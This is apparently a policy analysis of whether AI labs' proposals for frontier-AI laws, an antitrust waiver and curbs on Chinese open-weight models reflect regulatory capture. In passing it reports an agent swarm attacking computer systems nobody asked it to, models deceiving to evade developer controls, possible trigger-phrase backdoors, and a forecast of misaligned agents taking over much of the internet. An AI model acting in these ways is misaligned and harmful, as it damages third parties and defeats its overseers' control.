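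Meta has also supported age checks, but it wants Apple and Google to carry them out in their app stores. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund a group that campaigned for such laws. Meta opposes many rules on its own products, while the costs of this one would fall largely on two competitors. Its position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything Anthropic has proposed.

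In August 2024 TechCrunch reported that Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required labels in the data attached to AI-generated images, video and sound. All three belonged to the coalition behind C2PA, a leading technical standard for such labels. A trade group that represents Adobe and Microsoft had called the bill "unworkable" in April, before legislators amended it. The bill never got a final vote. It would have given the companies a head start, but C2PA is an open standard that competitors can use without paying a royalty like SawStop's 8 percent, so the companies had much less to gain than SawStop did.

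Less is on record about AI auditors, partly because the business is new. In 2025 Fathom, a non-profit, sponsored a California bill that would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The bill did not pass. It would have given anyone selling certificates a steady supply of customers, though Fathom would not necessarily have been a certifier itself.

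Amodei's plan would do the same for evaluators. He names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example of an evaluator that might work inside the companies. Even an evaluator that doesn't want a mandate for money has a reason to be lenient if it depends on a developer's goodwill, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's draft would have let developers pick their own evaluators. SawStop stood to gain from a demanding test that few rivals could pass. Auditors might instead want a law that makes everyone buy an audit but sets few requirements for what it covers, and legislators should check for both problems.

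### Conduct that costs money

A company that gives up revenue for safety offers better evidence of its sincerity than one that only asks for a rule. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

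These decisions count against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, that the companies invent dangers to frighten legislators. A company inventing a risk would have little reason to hold back its own product. According to VandeHei and Allen, many staff at both companies also think the strongest unreleased models are now too dangerous to sell, and some would like to stop training new ones.

But the decisions don't show that either company put the public ahead of its profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delay costs OpenAI $300 million in sales, and that a serious incident after release would cost it $10 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. A company that cared only about money would delay whenever it put the chance of an incident above 3 percent. OpenAI had recent reason to put it that high, because a swarm of its agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them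 to attack. Amodei gives that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company therefore lost only weeks of sales from a new model. Amodei also argues that careful conduct benefits a company. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes do too.

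Conduct that puts a company at a disadvantage can even strengthen its interest in a mandate. Once Anthropic has accepted evaluators and a slower schedule, it loses ground every month that its rivals do neither, and a law would end that disadvantage. A company in this position can still be completely sincere. DuPont, for example, wanted a treaty that bound its European competitors, and its scientists were right about the ozone layer.

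Anthropic could also undo its sacrifices. Amodei calls its measures "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework" and hopes to formalise them over time. SawStop's promise to charge no more than 8 percent was also voluntary, and the company no longer stood by it after a change of owner. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which will give them new owners.

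## The same checks applied to four AI proposals

AI companies can drop their voluntary measures at any time, so the wording of a law matters more than whether its advocates are sincere. Four proposals are specific enough to test with the six checks: the laws three American states have passed for frontier AI developers, the federal law Amodei outlined in November 2026, an antitrust waiver for safety talks, and restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download.

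### How far the comparison with saws goes

In both cases, companies with a financial stake in a rule, whether they support or oppose it, know more about its costs than the officials who would write it.

But Gass sold a fix for a hazard in other companies' saws, while frontier developers create the hazard they want governments to regulate. Gass needed a licence or a mandate to make a rival's saw safe. Because Anthropic can make its own models safer without anyone's permission, its conduct while it waits for a law is better evidence than SawStop's was. A law would also impose new costs on Anthropic, whereas SawStop's saws already had the brake that a mandate would have required.

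A saw injury mostly harms the person using the saw, but if an AI system attacks a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer. Mohorovic's argument that informed buyers can judge a risk for themselves is weak in that case.

The biggest difference is in the evidence of harm. Commission staff could argue about the guard because they had a yearly count of injuries. The gravest AI harms are forecasts, which hospital records can't confirm or refute. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

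Suppose such an event would cost $300 billion, and a rule costing $2 billion a year would remove a fifth of the risk. (The order of magnitude of the damage comes from Amodei, and the other figures are invented.) The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the event is above 2 / (300 × 0.2), or about 3.3 percent. At 1 percent the rule loses $1.4 billion a year, and at 10 percent it gains $4 billion. Honest analysts could easily disagree by that much, and many of the people best placed to estimate the chance work for the companies.

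SawStop could exclude rivals with patents, which expire. An AI law could exclude them through compliance costs or slow licensing, and those barriers last as long as the law does. Their effect on rivals depends on who is exempt, who sets the test and how long a decision can take. A promise to license patents on fair terms would not lower these barriers.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates two tiers of duties. The first tier covers every frontier developer, defined as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The second tier covers large frontier developers,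 those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act now has much the same structure. The table combines SB 53's text with summaries of the New York law by PolicyRisk and BillTrack50, two services that track legislation.

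| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500m | More than $500m |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one occurred |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
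| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026 that it was the first state law to require such audits.

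The revenue threshold is the best answer to the charge that these laws crush startups. A developer with $499 million in revenue is exempt from most of the duties. In California it is also exempt from the fines, because the penalty clause covers only large developers. Only companies just above the threshold have a real grievance.

SB 53 originally drew that line at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's author raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns and also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The higher line helped mid-sized companies, while removing the audits helped every company above it, including the largest labs. The audits are the place to start looking for capture in SB 53, because dropping them weakened the law. Showing capture would require finding out who asked for the change and establishing that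 the audits were worth having.

New York's legislature first chose a different test, applying its bill to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless lawmakers replaced the whole text with California's. Her stated objection was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise she reached with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

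The change of test matters because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab with billions from investors and no product yet could train one of the most capable models and still count as small. Covering any developer that meets either test would close this gap, but it would also burden well-funded newcomers, which the established labs might welcome. The case for it therefore depends on whether those newcomers train frontier models.

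The established labs have an advantage under these laws. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so they had less new work to do than a company starting from nothing, and a rule can raise rivals' costs in this way. But a newcomer can copy the structure of Anthropic's framework for free, which no saw manufacturer could do with SawStop's brake.

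In the laws' favour, they could begin to supply the count of incidents that AI policy lacks, though SB 53's definitions limit which incidents must be reported. Losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) stolen, counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Under those definitions, OpenAI may have had no duty to report its agents' attack on outside computer systems.

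The public will not see the individual reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The law provides for an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. Pittle could use the Commission's hospital data to challenge its finding on the guard, but outsiders will find it hard to do anything similar with a summary that leaves out the companies' names.

State officials differ in how freely they can repair these laws. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust them by regulation. New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also pay assessments that cover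 the regulator's administrative costs. This spares taxpayers but ties the regulator's budget to a handful of companies, and researchers should watch whether those companies get more of its attention than their critics do.

On the present evidence, the case that these laws reflect regulatory capture is weak, because they require little and exempt most small companies. They look more likely to achieve too little than to shut out competitors. A supporter's position on two amendments would show what it wants from the laws. One would make developers report any case in which a model breaks into an outside system, whether or not anyone is hurt. The other would tie the maximum fine to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. At a uniform 0.2 percent, the larger company would risk a $40 million fine. Both changes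 would burden the leading labs most, so it would be hard to accuse a lab that backed them of using the law against smaller rivals.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Amodei calls his proposal "an early outline", so there is no statutory text to examine. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, sets out most of its provisions:

- Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
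- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside the companies.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
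- An agency could block models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that officials can't block models arbitrarily or in secret.

#### What a wait would do

The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one. If every model has to wait 60 days before it can work on its successor, there can be at most about six generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait, however fast the models work. The wait would make a modest difference today, because training and testing a new model already take months. It would matter most if AI cut that time to weeks, which is the situation Amodei fears.

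The rule would need a definition of "significantly more capable", and a careless one would be easy to evade. If the threshold were a 10 percent improvement on the previous model, a company could make ten successive improvements of 9 percent and never have to wait, even though the final model would be more than twice as capable as the original (1.09^10 = 2.37). The law should compare each model with the last one that went through the waiting period.

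Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable model. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so both proposals for measuring the frontier come from companies that the limit would bind.

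#### Who would gain from it

In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine.

How much the wait would help the leading lab depends on how the requirement is worded. Suppose one lab finishes a model on day 0, a rival finishes an equally capable one on day 60, and the wait is 75 days.

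| Rule | Leader can use its model for research | Rival can use its model for research | Leader's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 days |
| Every company waits after its own advance | Day 75 | Day 135 | 60 days |
| Only the first model at a new level has to wait | Day 75 | Day 60 | –15 days |

If every company has to wait, the leader keeps its head start but does not extend it. If only the company with the first model has to wait, its rival overtakes it. Supporting the second version would hurt Anthropic badly while it is ahead, so its support would be strong evidence of sincerity. But that version is worse for safety, because an equally capable model is just as dangerous if it arrives second, so a legislator could reasonably choose the version that suits Anthropic better.

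The power to block training is a bigger threat to competition than the wait. Parekh describes that power, together with the capability limits, as close to a licence to train. Established labs would already be selling approved models when a newcomer reached the frontier and applied for permission, so if the agency took six months to decide, those labs would have six more months without that competitor. Stigler described this kind of barrier to entry. The defined process Amodei requests would help only if it included a deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal, and if the agency applied the same limits to models already on sale.

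Share prices are another way to look for the gain, as in the study of cotton dust. Anthropic's stock rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to Parekh. Investors evidently did not think the essay had damaged the company, but one morning's trading in a stock listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence, and they may have doubted that Congress would act. A better test would compare Anthropic's share price with those of its competitors each time the chance of a law changes.

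#### Evaluators and their powers

Amodei modelled the evaluators on bank examiners. According to 凤凰网, Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean and expert on bank regulation, told CNBC that the September version lacked what makes examiners effective. A bank examiner can order a bank to stop a line of business or replace its managers, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill said that if the companies pick the evaluators, limit what they see and ignore their findings, the result looks much like an internal compliance department.

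The November outline addresses part of this by giving the government power to block models, but it doesn't address Hill's other warnings. Bank examiners have missed major failures, and critics have accused them of getting too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which can strengthen large companies and make it harder for small ones to enter the market.

Evaluators can also miss dangers. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, said a serious danger might appear only under a combination of conditions the testers never tried. An evaluator's approval is therefore weaker evidence than the Commission's saw tests, in which a probe either got a deep cut or did not. If Congress adopts this part of the plan, the agency should assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the companies, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing the lab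 it examines.

#### Whether liability would be enough

David Sacks has proposed a less burdensome alternative. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he wants product liability to discipline them instead of government approval. A clear advantage of liability is that a startup that harms nobody pays nothing. It also worked to some extent on the saw manufacturers, because lawsuits like Osorio's gave them a reason to take the brake seriously.

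It works less well for very large harms. A company can't pay more than it is worth, and an incident that did $300 billion of damage would probably destroy much of the company's value before anyone collected. Victims might also struggle to prove which company's model had attacked them.

Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that obeying an AI law "should not protect AI companies from liability". Amodei also wants to let states exceed federal rules. Both positions count against the charge of regulatory capture, because a large developer would most want Congress to protect it from lawsuits and stricter state laws.

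Anthropic's leaked bill took the opposite position on state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing. One sentence in the next draft could settle which version the company wants, by stating that nothing in the act limits a person's right to sue or a state's power to set stricter safety rules. If Anthropic opposed a bill without that sentence, even one with everything else on Amodei's list, critics would have a much weaker case.

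#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done so far

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to improve future models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work.

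These measures cost money, whereas SawStop's pledge to release one patent cost it nothing unless the government adopted the rule. But 14 days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants for everyone. He has a fair reason for the difference, since a lab that waited three months alone might lose its lead to a less careful one. He could remove most of the doubt by promising to wait 60 days as soon as any two of his main competitors did the same.

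OpenAI's position makes that harder. Its leaders called for shared limits on the same day as Amodei, but Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI would be one of the companies most affected by Amodei's plan, and a voluntary system would let it choose its own pace. Terry (2026) finds in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. As with the saw manufacturers, a cool response from competitors is weak evidence about whether the plan is good.

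The case that the plan would benefit the public depends on two estimates that Congress would have to get from people with nothing to gain: how much the wait and the power to block training would reduce the chance of a disaster, and how much the public would lose from the delay, including through later access to medicines and other useful products. The plan could be well worth having if the risk is anywhere near as high as Amodei believes, but Congress would still need an independent estimate.

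### An antitrust waiver for safety talks

A company that slows down alone loses customers, but agreeing with competitors to slow down may break American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

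Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement.

The case for a waiver rests on a real incentive problem. Suppose a new generation of models costs each lab $10 billion. A lab that skipped a generation alone would save $10 billion but lose $15 billion in sales to its rivals, leaving it $5 billion worse off. If all the labs skipped it together, and customers had nowhere else to go, each would be $10 billion better off. A lab that cared about safety would therefore want an agreement, because it couldn't afford to skip a generation alone.

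A lab that cared only about money would want the antitrust waiver too. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the labs would keep the savings. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, accuses the labs of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The invented numbers show why the charge is plausible and why the request for a waiver can't confirm it.

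Judging by its public basis, the lawsuit is weaker than the worry behind it. SawStop's boycott complaint at least named a meeting, a vote and the participants. Four chief executives who endorse the same idea in public within nine hours may have agreed beforehand, or may each have seen that it was safe to speak once a rival had. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even if the rule would restrict competition. Emails or minutes showing a private agreement on training or release dates would strengthen the lawsuit.

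It is also unclear what a waiver would make possible. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results without a waiver. The saw manufacturers notified the Justice Department of their joint research venture on finger-sensing, under a law that reduces the legal risk of such projects, and then ran it for years. Companies can also ask the department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. Before granting anything broader, Congress should ask the labs for a list of the safety discussions that their lawyers have stopped, because a short list would mean that they don't need a waiver.

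In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on such an exemption in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby, and many of its members buy AI and would suffer if the labs stopped competing, so its choice of experts deserves some caution. The experts' answer still looks sensible for sharing test results and security warnings.

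The subscribers' lawsuit shows the limit of guidance. Regulators can promise not to sue, but only Congress can stop a customer from suing for triple damages. This gives the labs a better argument for legislation than the experts' answers suggest, though only for talks that a court might mistake for a cartel.

An antitrust waiver could protect the exchange of incident reports, test methods and security flaws, but exclude discussion of prices, customers, computing budgets and the dates of training runs and releases, even if labs describe it as safety work. A government lawyer could attend the meetings and publish the minutes, and the waiver could expire after two years. These terms would make the waiver useless for forming a cartel without much restricting cooperation on safety.

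An agreement on the pace of development would fall outside such a waiver, because the agreement would have to cover training dates. A legislature, or an agency that has to give public reasons, should make that decision. If Congress imposed a wait, the companies would not need permission to agree on one. The labs could object that Congress may take years, as the Commission did with saws. In an emergency, a government order with a short time limit would be better, since the labs would not be choosing how much to compete.

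### Restrictions on Chinese models

Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so American companies can run them on their own computers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report that called American companies' use of these models a security risk. The report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They warned that removing Chinese models later would take years.

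American developers have asked for different things. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three hardware bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as ways to hold China back while American labs slow down. Tighter chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to train new models but would leave existing ones available to American users.

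#### What the danger is

The privacy argument applies much more to a Chinese chatbot app, which can send users' conversations to China, than to a downloaded model running on a company's own servers, which need not send data anywhere. The developer might still have trained the downloaded model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and the model might be easier for a third party to manipulate.

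There is some evidence for the latter. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. Developers have since replaced the models it tested. The weakness may also come from less careful training rather than an intention to harm, in which case a poorly trained American model would be just as unsafe.

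Restricting federal contractors' use of the weights would do nothing to stop misuse by criminals, who can download them from anywhere in the world.

#### Who would pay and who would gain

The Record reports that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year running one, and a comparable American service costs $1 million a year. A ban would cost that company $800,000 a year. If a hidden flaw in the Chinese model would cause a $10 million loss, the ban is worth it only when the yearly chance of that loss is above 8 percent. For a power grid operator, which might lose $1 billion, the break-even chance is 0.08 percent.

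This is a good argument for the narrow scope that the committee chairs chose rather than a general ban, because a holiday rental site can probably bear a risk that a power grid probably can't.

A general ban has the strongest case for being regulatory capture of any measure in the four proposals, because much of the extra $800,000 would go to American developers. It would remove a cheaper substitute from the market, as butter producers once wanted governments to do with margarine. Its advocate would give up nothing in return, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI would both have to obey a law on frontier developers. The companies that now save money by using Chinese models would bear most of the cost, so they have their own reason to play down the danger.

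Developers also complain that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models. If that happens, it does harm the developers, but the harm is commercial. A lawsuit or trade sanction against the company responsible would be a more direct remedy than forbidding other companies to use its cheaper model. Officials should not count American labs' lost sales as part of the security risk.

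The recommendation to build up American open models partly counters the argument that a ban on Chinese models would be regulatory capture. If a company could switch to a free American model of similar quality, the ban would cost it little and bring OpenAI or Anthropic little extra revenue. But if the ban came first, it would give American developers several years of protected sales and might make them less interested in releasing open models.

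#### A test instead of a flag

A performance standard like the one proposed for saws would let sensitive agencies and contractors use any model that passed a security test, wherever its developer was based. Some Chinese models might pass and some American ones might fail, so a developer that wanted protection from competition would object, while one that wanted protection from unsafe models should be able to accept the standard.

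Such a test could miss hidden behaviour in a model, because testers can't try every phrase that might set it off. The saw test did not have this weakness. For weapons systems or the power grid, it may be reasonable to refuse any model from a rival country, even one that passes every test. The same worry is hard to extend to companies that write ordinary software, particularly since anyone can examine published weights, while outsiders can't examine a closed model in the same way.

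The committees could strengthen their case by publishing a list of security failures that investigators have traced to Chinese weights, compared with failures in American open models doing the same work. They could also publish a record of which AI developers met with their staff or supplied evidence. An American developer that supports the restrictions could help by releasing a strong open model of its own before they took effect, since it would then be offering its competitors' customers a free alternative instead of gaining their business.
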